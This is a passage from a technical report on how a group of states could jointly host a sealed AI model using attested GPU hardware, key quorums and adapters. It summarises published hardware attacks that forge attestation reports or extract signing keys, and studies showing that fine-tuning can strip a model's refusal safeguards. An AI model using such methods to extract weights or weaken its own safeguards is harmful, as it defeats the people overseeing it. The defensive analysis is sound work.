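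When the power fails or the program crashes, the enclave loses the key and the decrypted weights from its memory, and the quorum must release the key again. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* describes this step for the Confidential Consortium Framework, where members must submit a set number of shares before the service can read its private data. Officials would not have to respond to each crash, because each state's server could check the report and send the share automatically if the fingerprint was on its approved list.

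Two common shortcuts for restarting would weaken a lease. The first is sealing, in which the processor encrypts the key so that only the same processor can recover it. If the program sealed the file key, the host could restart it and get a fresh lease without asking anyone. The sealed key also can't be recovered if the processor breaks. Sharemind's *Recovery From Backup*, which documents a platform for confidential data analysis, describes a second route for that case, in which every stakeholder must supply a key share before a new processor can take over.

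The other shortcut is to let one enclave pass the key to another. QuorumOS's *qos_core 0.7.0* lets a new machine get the key from one that already has it, after an attestation check but without new shares from the operators. This would be convenient for the civil service in the earlier example, which needed 93 servers. But the key would have to keep its original deadline, or a host could move the model to a new machine whenever a lease was about to expire.

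Restarting can also be slow. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 63-gigabyte open model, onto one confidential B300 GPU with the default software. After they rewrote the loader to use several encrypted channels at once, it took 8.4 seconds. At those rates, a terabyte-sized model such as Mistral Large 4 would take about 80 minutes with the default software and a little over two minutes with the rewritten loader. Loading several GPUs in parallel would be faster.

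The host can still switch the machine off. NVIDIA's documentation excludes attacks on availability from the threats its confidential containers protect against. If one member hosts the model for the others, that member can cut off their access at any time.

### What confidential mode costs

The GPU itself computes at nearly full speed. Yin and Wang measured a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown occurs where data and commands cross the encrypted links.

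Asad and Grunseid traced the largest of these losses to the commands that start work on the GPU. Starting one piece of work on a B200 took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Common serving software starts about 185 pieces of work for each step of a model, so confidential mode adds about 2.2 milliseconds per step. In their test of a 9-billion-parameter model, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, and output fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Serving more users at once makes each step longer but leaves the added 2.2 milliseconds unchanged, so the percentage loss is smaller. Better software removes most of the delay by bundling the commands. It also copies finished tokens back to the main processor in the background so the GPU does not wait.

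All their measurements come from one server with two Intel processors, TDX and eight B200 chips. They ran each test with and without protection on the same machine:

| Model and conditions | GPUs | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned software | 1 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
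| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, 2,048-token answers | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, 256-token answers | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, tuned, 4,000-token prompts | 8 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, tuned, 32,000-token prompts | 8 | 2% |

The overhead is larger for short answers because the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The 1–3% figure applies to tuned software and fairly long answers. The researchers work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not time attestation or startup.

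Other studies have found both similar and larger performance losses. NVIDIA, which also has an interest in the result, ran Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server and lost between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, lost 13–27% in their heavier tests on single B300 GPUs with default software. Changing one scheduling setting brought a protected GPU within about 1% of an unprotected one with the same setting. But that setting slows an unprotected GPU, so the protected one was still about 9% slower than an unprotected GPU at its best.

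In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested the older H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, using a single chip rented from Google Cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed, while the other studies divide by the unprotected speed. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. The larger model's throughput peaked at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity. They did not measure which steps caused the slowdown, and they ran the tests with Secure Boot, one of the usual startup protections, turned off.

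An earlier ETH Zurich paper, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), reported a smaller loss of 4–8% on the same generation of chip. The test used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure. The machine had an AMD processor and different software, either of which might explain the gap.

Most of their work was on enclaves without a GPU. They ran Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel server processors and lost less than 10% of throughput, while each token took up to 20% longer. These results held only when the model fitted in the memory attached to one processor. When it was spread over two, TDX lost 12–24%, and SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, became up to 230% slower. The 70-billion-parameter model took more than 200 milliseconds per token, slower than most people read. For a small model with few users, a processor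 enclave could still be the cheaper choice, since the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token. Intel supported the work with hardware and money.

The agency of 1,000 people needs 40 million tokens a day, so whether it needs one server or two depends on which of these percentages applies. A server that normally produces 43 million tokens a day would produce 42 million after a 3% loss, which is enough. It would produce only 37 million after a 15% loss and 26 million after a 39% loss, so the agency would need a second server in either case.

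Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs exchange more data. Asad and Grunseid found that each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on all eight B200s took 13% longer in confidential mode, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. These results matter for proposals such as model locking, in which chips keep the weights encrypted from the start of training. But leading developers train on many thousands of GPUs, and nobody appears to have published measurements of confidential training at that scale.

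### Room for a trillion parameters

One protected server with eight B200 chips can hold a trillion-parameter model. Each chip has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of 1,464 gigabytes, and confidential mode takes up only 0.7 gigabytes per chip. Mistral Large 4, at one byte per parameter, would leave about 400 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. However, the largest model that Asad and Grunseid or NVIDIA report testing has 397 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4 has about 2.6 times as many parameters in total and three times as many active ones.

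Such a server depends on encrypted traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10–18% and made short messages take about four times as long. The H100 generation does not encrypt NVLink. Its eight-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs to one customer and treats the wiring between them as private. That may be enough for a company renting from a cloud provider, but it is much weaker protection when the host is a government that has its own laboratories and keeps the server in its own building.

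Even on Blackwell, attestation does not cover the host software that sets up the switches carrying NVLink traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a customer cannot yet verify this software or the routes it has programmed. They measured protected traffic between two B300 chips at 510 gigabytes per second, but a fault in the same host software prevented them from testing all eight chips.

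Larger models need several servers, whose GPUs normally exchange data directly over the network. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to pass through the main processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues give a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection, and expect a large overhead. That limit would rule out dividing each matrix between servers. But a group could instead give each server some of the model's layers, which takes so little traffic that 3 gigabytes per second would be more than enough.

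NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, avoids the problem by making the protected unit larger. It is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and according to VentureBeat it is the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. The GPUs have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough to hold Kimi K3 at its full 5.6 terabytes. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would sell it from the second half of the year. NVIDIA claims it runs nearly as fast as unprotected hardware, but independent measurements do not seem to exist yet.

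### Who already serves models this way

The largest known service of this kind is probably Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to NVIDIA, it began using Blackwell chips with confidential computing in Google's data centres this year, in addition to Apple's own machines. The service is designed to keep users' data from the operators. Edgeless Systems, a German company, sells a confidential chat service to European governments and regulated industries for the same purpose.

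Sharing a model between states more closely resembles deployments in which a supplier puts its secret model on a customer's premises. Google offers its Gemini models this way on confidential B200 servers, which are meant to hide the customer's prompts from Google and the model's code from the customer, according to IT-Online. Dell and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, use confidential Blackwell chips to protect SpaceXAI's weights on Dell's systems. Fortanix (2026) sells software that lets other developers distribute models in a similar way. These suppliers evidently trust the hardware enough to risk valuable weights on it, at least with customers they could sue for breach of contract.

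None of these services appears to split the key among several parties. Usually, a single key service releases the key once attestation succeeds, and its operator can refuse the next request. A quorum could replace that service using software much like Turnkey's, without new chips. The lease would be the newer part, because customers of these services want a model that keeps running.

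## What the host of attested hardware can still extract

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA built confidential computing mainly for cloud customers who worry about a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator but assume that the cloud company keeps strangers away from the servers. When one state hosts a model for several others, the members have to hide the weights from the host itself. The host can open the servers, choose the guards, buy identical machines to practise on and spend years on the attack. It needs to succeed only once, because a copy taken from a chip is as permanent as one that a quorum decrypts on purpose.

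*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel and AMD rely on memory encryption to stop passive physical attacks, such as analysing memory chips removed from a server, but explicitly do not promise protection against a host who actively tampers with the hardware.

### Forging a report or reading the memory

In the earlier toy example, the program in the enclave picked the private key 4, published 16, and used the 4 to unlock the members' key shares. A host that can sign false attestation reports can pick the 4 itself without an enclave, sign a report stating that a protected machine picked it, and unlock the shares when they arrive. A host that can read a genuine enclave's memory can learn the 4 from there and unlock the shares it passed to the enclave. Either way, the host gets the file key and can decrypt the weights already on its disks.

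A host that steals an attestation signing key gets no weights until the members next release their shares, which they do after every restart. The host can cause a restart by cutting the power. It can forge the attestation report on any computer, so a key from one processor, perhaps one bought on the open market, may be enough. Reading a machine's memory exposes only the weights that machine holds, which is all of them if it runs the whole model.

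### Attacks on the main processor

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, described a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted traffic. Current Intel and AMD server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise values that recur. The researchers used this to recover the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation reports. They could then forge reports for unprotected machines that passed as coming from a fully updated machine. The device cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

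Secret, a blockchain network, keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its participating machines. The researchers also extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain that master key. A group of states that gave one file key to an enclave in every member country would have the same weakness.

Researchers have published several attacks of this kind within a year. The times and some of the costs below come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses attested hardware. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory.

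| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical, DDR4 servers | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel signing key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, DDR4 servers | Low | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, DDR5 servers | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Intel signing key; other keys from inside Intel and AMD enclaves |
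| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Software control, including firmware | No special equipment | AMD root secret, one processor generation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Software control and brief physical access | Under $200 | Control of Intel virtual machines and forged reports; less on AMD |

Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The newest attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), uses a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version, so when the board silently discards some writes, the processor goes on using old data. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge its reports.

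Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. AMD had also declined to act on *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a report from a team that included several Battering RAM researchers. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

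That position is reasonable for a cloud customer, but a group of states whose host may be dishonest would be relying on the chips for protection that their makers have declined to promise.

A fix would probably require new processors, because Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption through an update. An earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte, and a server for a large model needs a lot of protected memory. AMD does sometimes patch flaws that it considers out of scope, as it did in late 2025 with firmware updates for the flaw described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

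### A root secret taken by software

The AMD result in the table required no physical access to the machine. Each AMD server processor derives its report-signing key by repeatedly hashing a secret seed stored in the chip. Older firmware gets a value that the chip has hashed more times. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, an attacker who breaks old firmware should not be able to sign as new firmware.

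Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation with AMD's current protection. They used old firmware to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses, the one-time switches that store the chip's secrets. Anyone with the seed can sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

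AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it does not work on later firmware. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. This answer helps an owner protecting a machine from outsiders, but a dishonest host can install the old firmware on purpose, take the seed, and sign reports that falsely show the newest version. The quorum can avoid this attack by refusing key shares to every Milan processor, since Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on that generation.

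### The memory on the GPU

These attacks all reach the weights through the main processor, which receives the file key and attests to the whole machine. None of them reads GPU memory, where the weights stay while the model runs. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. They then ran two applications without protection, including a chat interface for a language model, and the checks still passed.

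Other researchers have read GPU memory, but on different hardware. Rowhammer attacks access one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which can give the attacker's program control it should not have. *GPUBreach* (2026) used this to read weights from a running language-model server. Turning on the GPU's error correction stopped that attack. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor, a later attack from much the same group, got past error correction on four workstation cards. These cards are from the generation before NVIDIA's confidential mode and use a different type of memory from data-centre GPUs. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU, which confidential mode is meant to prevent.

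A host with a laboratory would more likely attack the chip itself. The sources disagree about whether the chip's memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100's memory is unprotected and that the newer Blackwell chips encrypt theirs, but they had no access to a Blackwell chip in confidential mode to test this. *CloakLM* (2026) agrees with Yin and Wang that neither generation encrypts its memory, and says that encrypting every access would be prohibitively slow. The members should probably assume that anyone who can tap this memory can read the weights.

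The GPU's memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor and has no socket for a cheap device. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical probing of this memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). No one appears to have published an attack that taps it on a confidential GPU, but state laboratories do not publish their attacks.

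One hobby project shows that NVIDIA's chips can be physically attacked. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher who writes as Kate briefly disturbed the power supply of an A100-generation chip during startup and was able to write fuses that NVIDIA had locked. She used this to switch on memory that NVIDIA had disabled, and said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had designed the circuit board for her. She did not extract a secret key, and the A100 has no confidential mode, but newer GPUs also store their signing key in fuses.

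### Who holds the signing keys

The members rely on certificates from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies. An AMD attestation report, for example, traces back to AMD's root key, and anyone who controls that key can certify a processor that does not exist.

Arm, a British company, has designed a comparable system, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercial hardware for it. The post on permissionless TEEs argues that the US government could obtain signing keys with a national security letter, a demand for records that comes with a gag order. It reports that over 11,000 of these letters were issued in 2023. The argument depends on the assumption that Intel and AMD keep key material for each chip they ship, which the author calls speculative. It is also unclear whether such a letter could be used to obtain a signing key.

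A signing key is useful only to someone who can also replace the real machine with a fake one. If the United States hosted the model, it would control the machines and have legal power over the companies that vouch for them. The nine-state AGI project described earlier would put half of its computing in the United States. Any other host would control the machines but have no legal power over those companies, so it would need an attack like those described above.

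A third party might also redirect the members' connection to a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented this. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing can give countries real independence from their suppliers.

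### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation shows which program is running but not where. Chuang and colleagues report that since their attack, several services have begun to check location as well. The available schemes differ in who vouches for it:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the location | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design in *Proof of Cloud* | The data centre, through a second security chip in the same machine | Prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors |
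| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses who check each processor | In use; automated levels not yet deployed |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The operator, by signing for its own processors | Specification published, tools not yet released |
| List of approved processors | The customers themselves | Blockchain services are introducing it |

Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre's owner is honest, because a cloud company caught attacking its customers would lose far more than it gained. Such an attack in a commercial data centre also needs several people, any of whom might talk. In a state's own facility, the people involved would all be officials sworn to secrecy, and the state might think the weights worth a scandal. Proof that the machine is in the host's approved data centre would then only confirm to the members that the most likely attacker has it.

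The schemes would be more useful if the data centre's owner were a company or country with no interest in the weights. For a site run by a member state, the human witnesses and the list of processors are the better model, because the members can send their own inspectors to record each processor and then refuse key shares to any that are not on the list.

### Guards and seals

Jointly guarded sites remain a proposal, and no group of states appears to have tried one for an AI model. The guards would only need to cut the power before anyone opened a server, not hold off the host's army. Cutting the power clears the key and the weights from memory. Restarting the model would then require a quorum, unless the program had sealed its key to the processor.

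The same rule makes the cheap devices harder to use. Fitting one between a processor and its memory normally requires switching the machine off, which stops the model until the members release the key again. If inspectors examine the server before every release, the host has to hide the device from them. An unexplained restart would also be a warning, although the host could blame a power failure.

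Seals and tamper-evident cases show the members that somebody has opened a machine, perhaps after the weights have been extracted. They deter a host that fears exposure, but a case that erases the key when opened would protect the weights better. Aarne and Petrie's proposals rely on tamper-proof enclosures, which nobody appears to have tested against a state in this role. Researchers are also working on chips that, instead of storing their signing key, regenerate it from tiny irregularities in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The post on permissionless TEEs describes a four-year programme for the signing component alone.

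### Dividing the model among protected sites

Adding sites protects the members against a cutoff, but it gives attackers more chances if each site can open the whole model. Suppose each host has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of secretly extracting the weights. Over five years, the risk of at least one extraction is about 10% with one site and 51% with seven. If the members instead divided the weights into seven secret shares, with any five needed to rebuild them, and kept each share in an enclave at a different site, an attacker would have to break at least five sites. If the risks were independent, the chance of that over five years would be about one in 7,000.

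The risks would not be independent, since one flaw might compromise every site and five hosts might cooperate. The calculations would also be as slow as the other secret-shared ones, which would take three hours per answer even by the optimistic estimate.

Dividing the layers among the sites is much faster. Each site would run a seventh of them in its own enclaves. Each part would need its own file key, because with a shared key a single forged attestation report would be enough to decrypt the whole model. With separate keys, a host that forged a report or broke its own enclaves would get only its own part, and would still have to retrain the rest or find partners who had broken their enclaves. Researchers have tested enclaves and split models separately, but apparently not together on a large model.

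The members could use Intel processors at some sites and AMD processors at others, so an attacker would need two methods. But the GPUs would probably all come from NVIDIA, and a flaw in them could expose every site.

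## Adapting a shared model without holding its weights

Guards and separate sites protect a model that every member uses exactly as the supplier trained it, but few governments would be content with an unmodified model. It may write poor Khmer, give poor answers about a country's tax code, and refuse a forensic laboratory's questions about explosives. It will not have been trained on the country's classified reports. A member's access to the weights determines how much of this it can change.

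### From instructions to retraining

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. The state writes standing instructions, and a search program adds relevant passages from the state's documents to each prompt. This technique, called retrieval, suits law well because officials can replace a statute in the library on the day parliament amends it. But instructions cannot teach a model a language it barely knows, and the documents pass through whatever machine runs the model.

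Fine-tuning, or further training on a modest set of examples, adapts a model more deeply. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. *PrivTune* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface, where the customer uploads a file of examples for OpenAI to train on. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), the most capable models are typically available only through remote interfaces, and providers usually offer fine-tuning for only some of them. The state also has to show the provider its training data, which rules out classified reports.

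Attested hardware could remove that objection. The state would encrypt its examples for a program the quorum had approved, and the program would train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, alongside the sealed model. Neither the host nor the supplier would see the examples.

Full retraining adjusts every weight and can change the model most. It needs far more memory because the usual training method stores a correction and two running averages for each weight it adjusts. At a total of 12 bytes per weight, Mistral Large 4 would need 12.6 terabytes, or nine servers with eight B200 chips each, not counting memory for the data being processed.

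| Method | Access the state needs | What it keeps after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieval | Sending prompts | Its instructions and documents, which work with other models |
| Provider's fine-tuning interface | Uploading examples | Its examples |
| Adapter trained in protected hardware | A sealed machine that the quorum approves | Its examples, and perhaps an adapter it cannot use |
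| Full retraining | Plaintext weights, or many sealed machines | With plaintext weights, the whole adapted model |

### The arithmetic of an adapter

The most common kind of adapter comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 2,048 × 2,048, B might be 2,048 × 8 and A 8 × 2,048, where 8 is the rank. Training adjusts only A and B, and B starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first.

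For a rank-1 example, let W be [1 2 / 3 4], the matrix from the earlier rotation example, which turned the input (5, 6) into (17, 39). Let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (1, 1). The adapter multiplies the input by A to get 5 + 6 = 11, then multiplies B by 11 to get (11, 22). The adapted layer outputs (17, 39) + (11, 22) = (28, 61).

The adapter needs r × (rows + columns) numbers, where r is the rank, while W needs rows × columns. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, used rank 8 on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. With the matrix sizes from their cost estimate, which slightly simplify the real model, the count is:

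| Matrices | Size of each | Weights | Adapter numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for attention | 2,048 × 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| 3 for the rest of the layer | 2,048 × 8,192 | 50,331,648 | 245,760 |
| All 7, in one layer | | 67,108,864 | 376,832 |
| All 16 layers | | 1,073,741,824 | 6,029,312 |

The adapter is 0.56% of the size of the weights it modifies. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 12 megabytes and the weights take up 2.1 gigabytes. This percentage shrinks as the matrices grow.

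Without W, the adapter in the small example produces (11, 22), a correction to an output that can't be computed. The adapter is hardly more useful with a different model, because A and B were trained to correct this particular W. Even the supplier's next model would normally need a new adapter.

Handing out adapters is still risky, because training computes A and B from the hidden weights, and a member might choose its examples so that an adapter reveals information about those weights. About 180 adapters of the size above would contain as many numbers as the matrices they modify. The enclave could prevent such leaks by encrypting each adapter so that only another approved enclave can decrypt it. The member would lose little, since it can't use the adapter without the model.

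### What adaptation does to bargaining

Adaptation makes a cutoff more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry using an unmodified hosted model could switch to a rival for 2 million euros. It then spends 6 million collecting and correcting examples, 4 million training and testing an adapter, and 5 million fitting its software and procedures to the result. If the supplier cuts it off, the ministry can reuse the examples but has to repeat the other work, so switching costs 11 million. The supplier could demand new conditions that cost the ministry almost that much before switching became cheaper. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it arises even if the supplier did not plan it when it signed the contract.

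A state can limit its exposure by spending on materials that work with any model, such as examples, test questions and corrected translations. The ministry could also occasionally train a second adapter on an open model, which would cost little compared with collecting the examples and would show how much worse the fallback was.

The adapter itself may also need protection from the supplier. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) copied adapters whose base model was known. Using the intermediate numbers for a single batch of 32 texts, they fitted a copy that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Using only the final scores, they reached about 94% agreement. The task was sorting texts into a few categories, and on the easier data sets a model trained without the attack already agreed with the original up to 92% of the time. On the hardest data set, the attack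 raised agreement from at most 72% to at least 83%. A supplier that has the base weights and sees a member's traffic is in a similar position to these attackers. Because an adapter can memorise parts of its training data, a copy might also reveal some of the documents.

### Training on encrypted data

Cryptography could, in principle, replace the sealed chip. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes fine-tuning a small language model under homomorphic encryption. The server holds readable base weights and computes on a client's encrypted texts, so the adapter it trains is also encrypted.

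LoRA helps here for a different reason than usual: it leaves few encrypted weights to multiply by. In one test, a product of the size the model uses took 0.275 seconds with unencrypted weights and 1.259 seconds with encrypted ones. LoRA reduced the trained weights from 368 ciphertexts to 15. Together with a simpler substitute for softmax, it cut a training step from 424 seconds to 61 on one GPU.

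The model had only two layers. One pass through a data set took between 7 and 202 hours on eight consumer GPUs. The average score over six language tests fell from 0.707 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.662 under encryption. Rho and colleagues call the loss minimal, but the score on the grammatical judgement test fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

Zhang and colleagues reported this month that their system, FELID, trains the same kind of two-layer model eight times as fast. The 650 seconds mentioned earlier cover a complete training step on one H200 chip, and bootstrapping still takes 407 of them. The comparison overstates the speedup because it uses a rerun of Rho and colleagues' method with a different software library, which takes 5,238 seconds for 16 texts. Rho and colleagues' original timings appear to be for one text each, which implies about 820 seconds for 16 texts on a cheaper chip.

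Xie and colleagues used multi-party computation on a larger model, secret-sharing the training of an adapter for RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. The adapter has rank 4, applies to two matrices in each of the last eight layers, and contains only 131,072 numbers. Accuracy averaged 82.2%, compared with 83.2% for the same training without protection. The arithmetic occasionally fails and produces corrections that are far too large, so the computation checks for these and skips the step without revealing the skip to the machines. It skipped about 10% of the steps on short film reviews and half on longer texts, with little effect on accuracy.

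| System | Protection | Model | Work done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Two layers | One text | 61 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Two layers | 16 texts | 650 seconds |
| Frery and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption, with the client's help | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 tokens | 58 minutes |
| Xie and colleagues | MPC between two parties | RoBERTa-large | Whole run, 100 to 150 steps of 32 texts | 2.5 to 12 hours on a fast network, 28 to 126 on a slow one |

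The last row leaves out the random numbers that a trusted dealer prepares beforehand. Even so, its result is a large improvement on *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which avoided the backward half of training because ordinary fine-tuning in MPC was too resource-intensive to be practical. On the film reviews, *SecP-Tuning* took 8.8 hours, and fine-tuning every weight took 65.9 hours.

None of the four systems keeps the base weights secret, as a group of states would need. Rho's and Zhang's servers can read the weights, and the other two systems treat them as public. Frery and colleagues' method would also reveal the weights to the client, which receives the decrypted result of every matrix product. A client that sent a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere would get back one column of the matrix, and 2,048 such lists would reveal all of it. With a secret base model, the large matrix products that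 these systems keep fast would also become slow. The 4.6-fold slowdown that Rho and colleagues measured is smaller than the factor of 15 estimated earlier for Llama-3-8B, but it applies to a method that is already impractical. At 216 seconds per token, Frery and colleagues' laptop GPU would need two and a half days for one training step on a 1,000-token document.

For a model of useful size, that leaves attested hardware, where confidential mode slowed training by 11–24% in the tests described earlier.

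### Proving what produced an adapter

Attestation can show which base model and data produced a finished model, as well as which program is running. In *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a program inside the enclave computes fingerprints of the base model, the training data, the settings and the result. The processor then signs a report containing these fingerprints, a random challenge and evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. Anyone who trusts the hardware can use the report to check where the result came from, without seeing either model or the data.

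Training data are hard to fingerprint because they are often too large for protected memory, and training reads them from an untrusted disk in random order. The researchers therefore convert each record to a number as the program reads it and multiply the numbers modulo a large prime. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 7, modulo 23, the product is 13 in any order. If the host replaced the second record with one that gives 6, the product would be 11. Each number also depends on the record's position in the file, so the host cannot exchange two records without detection.

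In tests on one H100, these checks added at most 2.3% to fine-tuning time for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B took 262 minutes instead of 258. The threat model excludes physical attacks, so a host that can forge attestation reports could also forge an adapter's history.

Within a group, the state that owns the data would use such a report to confirm that the host had trained on its examples and not on a poisoned set. The supplier would use it to confirm that the adapter came from a data set that had passed an agreed screening program, even if the contents were classified.

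Other methods rely less on special chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a provider that trains on ordinary processors at full speed and records fingerprints of the intermediate states. An enclave on a main processor then recomputes parts of the work to check it. A customer can check the provider's work while the weights stay secret, but the provider can still see the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. With these proofs, the members would not have to trust American chipmakers, but the proofs are slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an old image classifier.

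### When training weakens the safeguards

Suppliers worry that a member's adapter will stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. This can happen by accident. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews one explanation, which is that safety training changes only a small part of the weights and mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so later training easily disturbs it.

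Providers screen the examples that customers upload. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it passed the data through its moderation system. Such filters catch openly harmful examples but can miss harmless-looking ones that also do damage. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains that repairing the model afterwards is also difficult, because the provider may not know which examples caused the damage, and the adapted model may still do its stated job well.

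Researchers have therefore tried to add the protection earlier. That paper proposes strengthening the model before any customer trains it. Other researchers restrict the training itself, for example by allowing only changes that do not alter the safety-related part of the weights. These methods suit a shared model in an enclave because the member cannot switch them off, whereas a recipient of plaintext weights could train without them.

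In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrate a model's learning in a subset of its weights and keep the list of those weights secret. The released model works normally, but fine-tuning it without the list achieves little. A state supplying such a model could also withhold the list, which a recipient state would need to teach the model its own language.

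In a shared system, it is more practical to check an adapter after training. The enclave could run the model with the new adapter on a fixed set of test requests and reject the adapter if the model refused too few of them. It should then load only adapters with approved fingerprints, one at a time, since two that pass separately might fail together. The test would detect failures only on the kinds of request it included.

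Some changes to refusals are legitimate, such as the forensic laboratory's. The quorum would have to decide which members could have them. An adapter makes this easier than a new model would, because the enclave can apply it only to the laboratory's requests.

### What countries have built

No country appears to run a national model that is sealed and shared in this way. Governments have instead adapted open-weight models, trained their own or bought a localised service.

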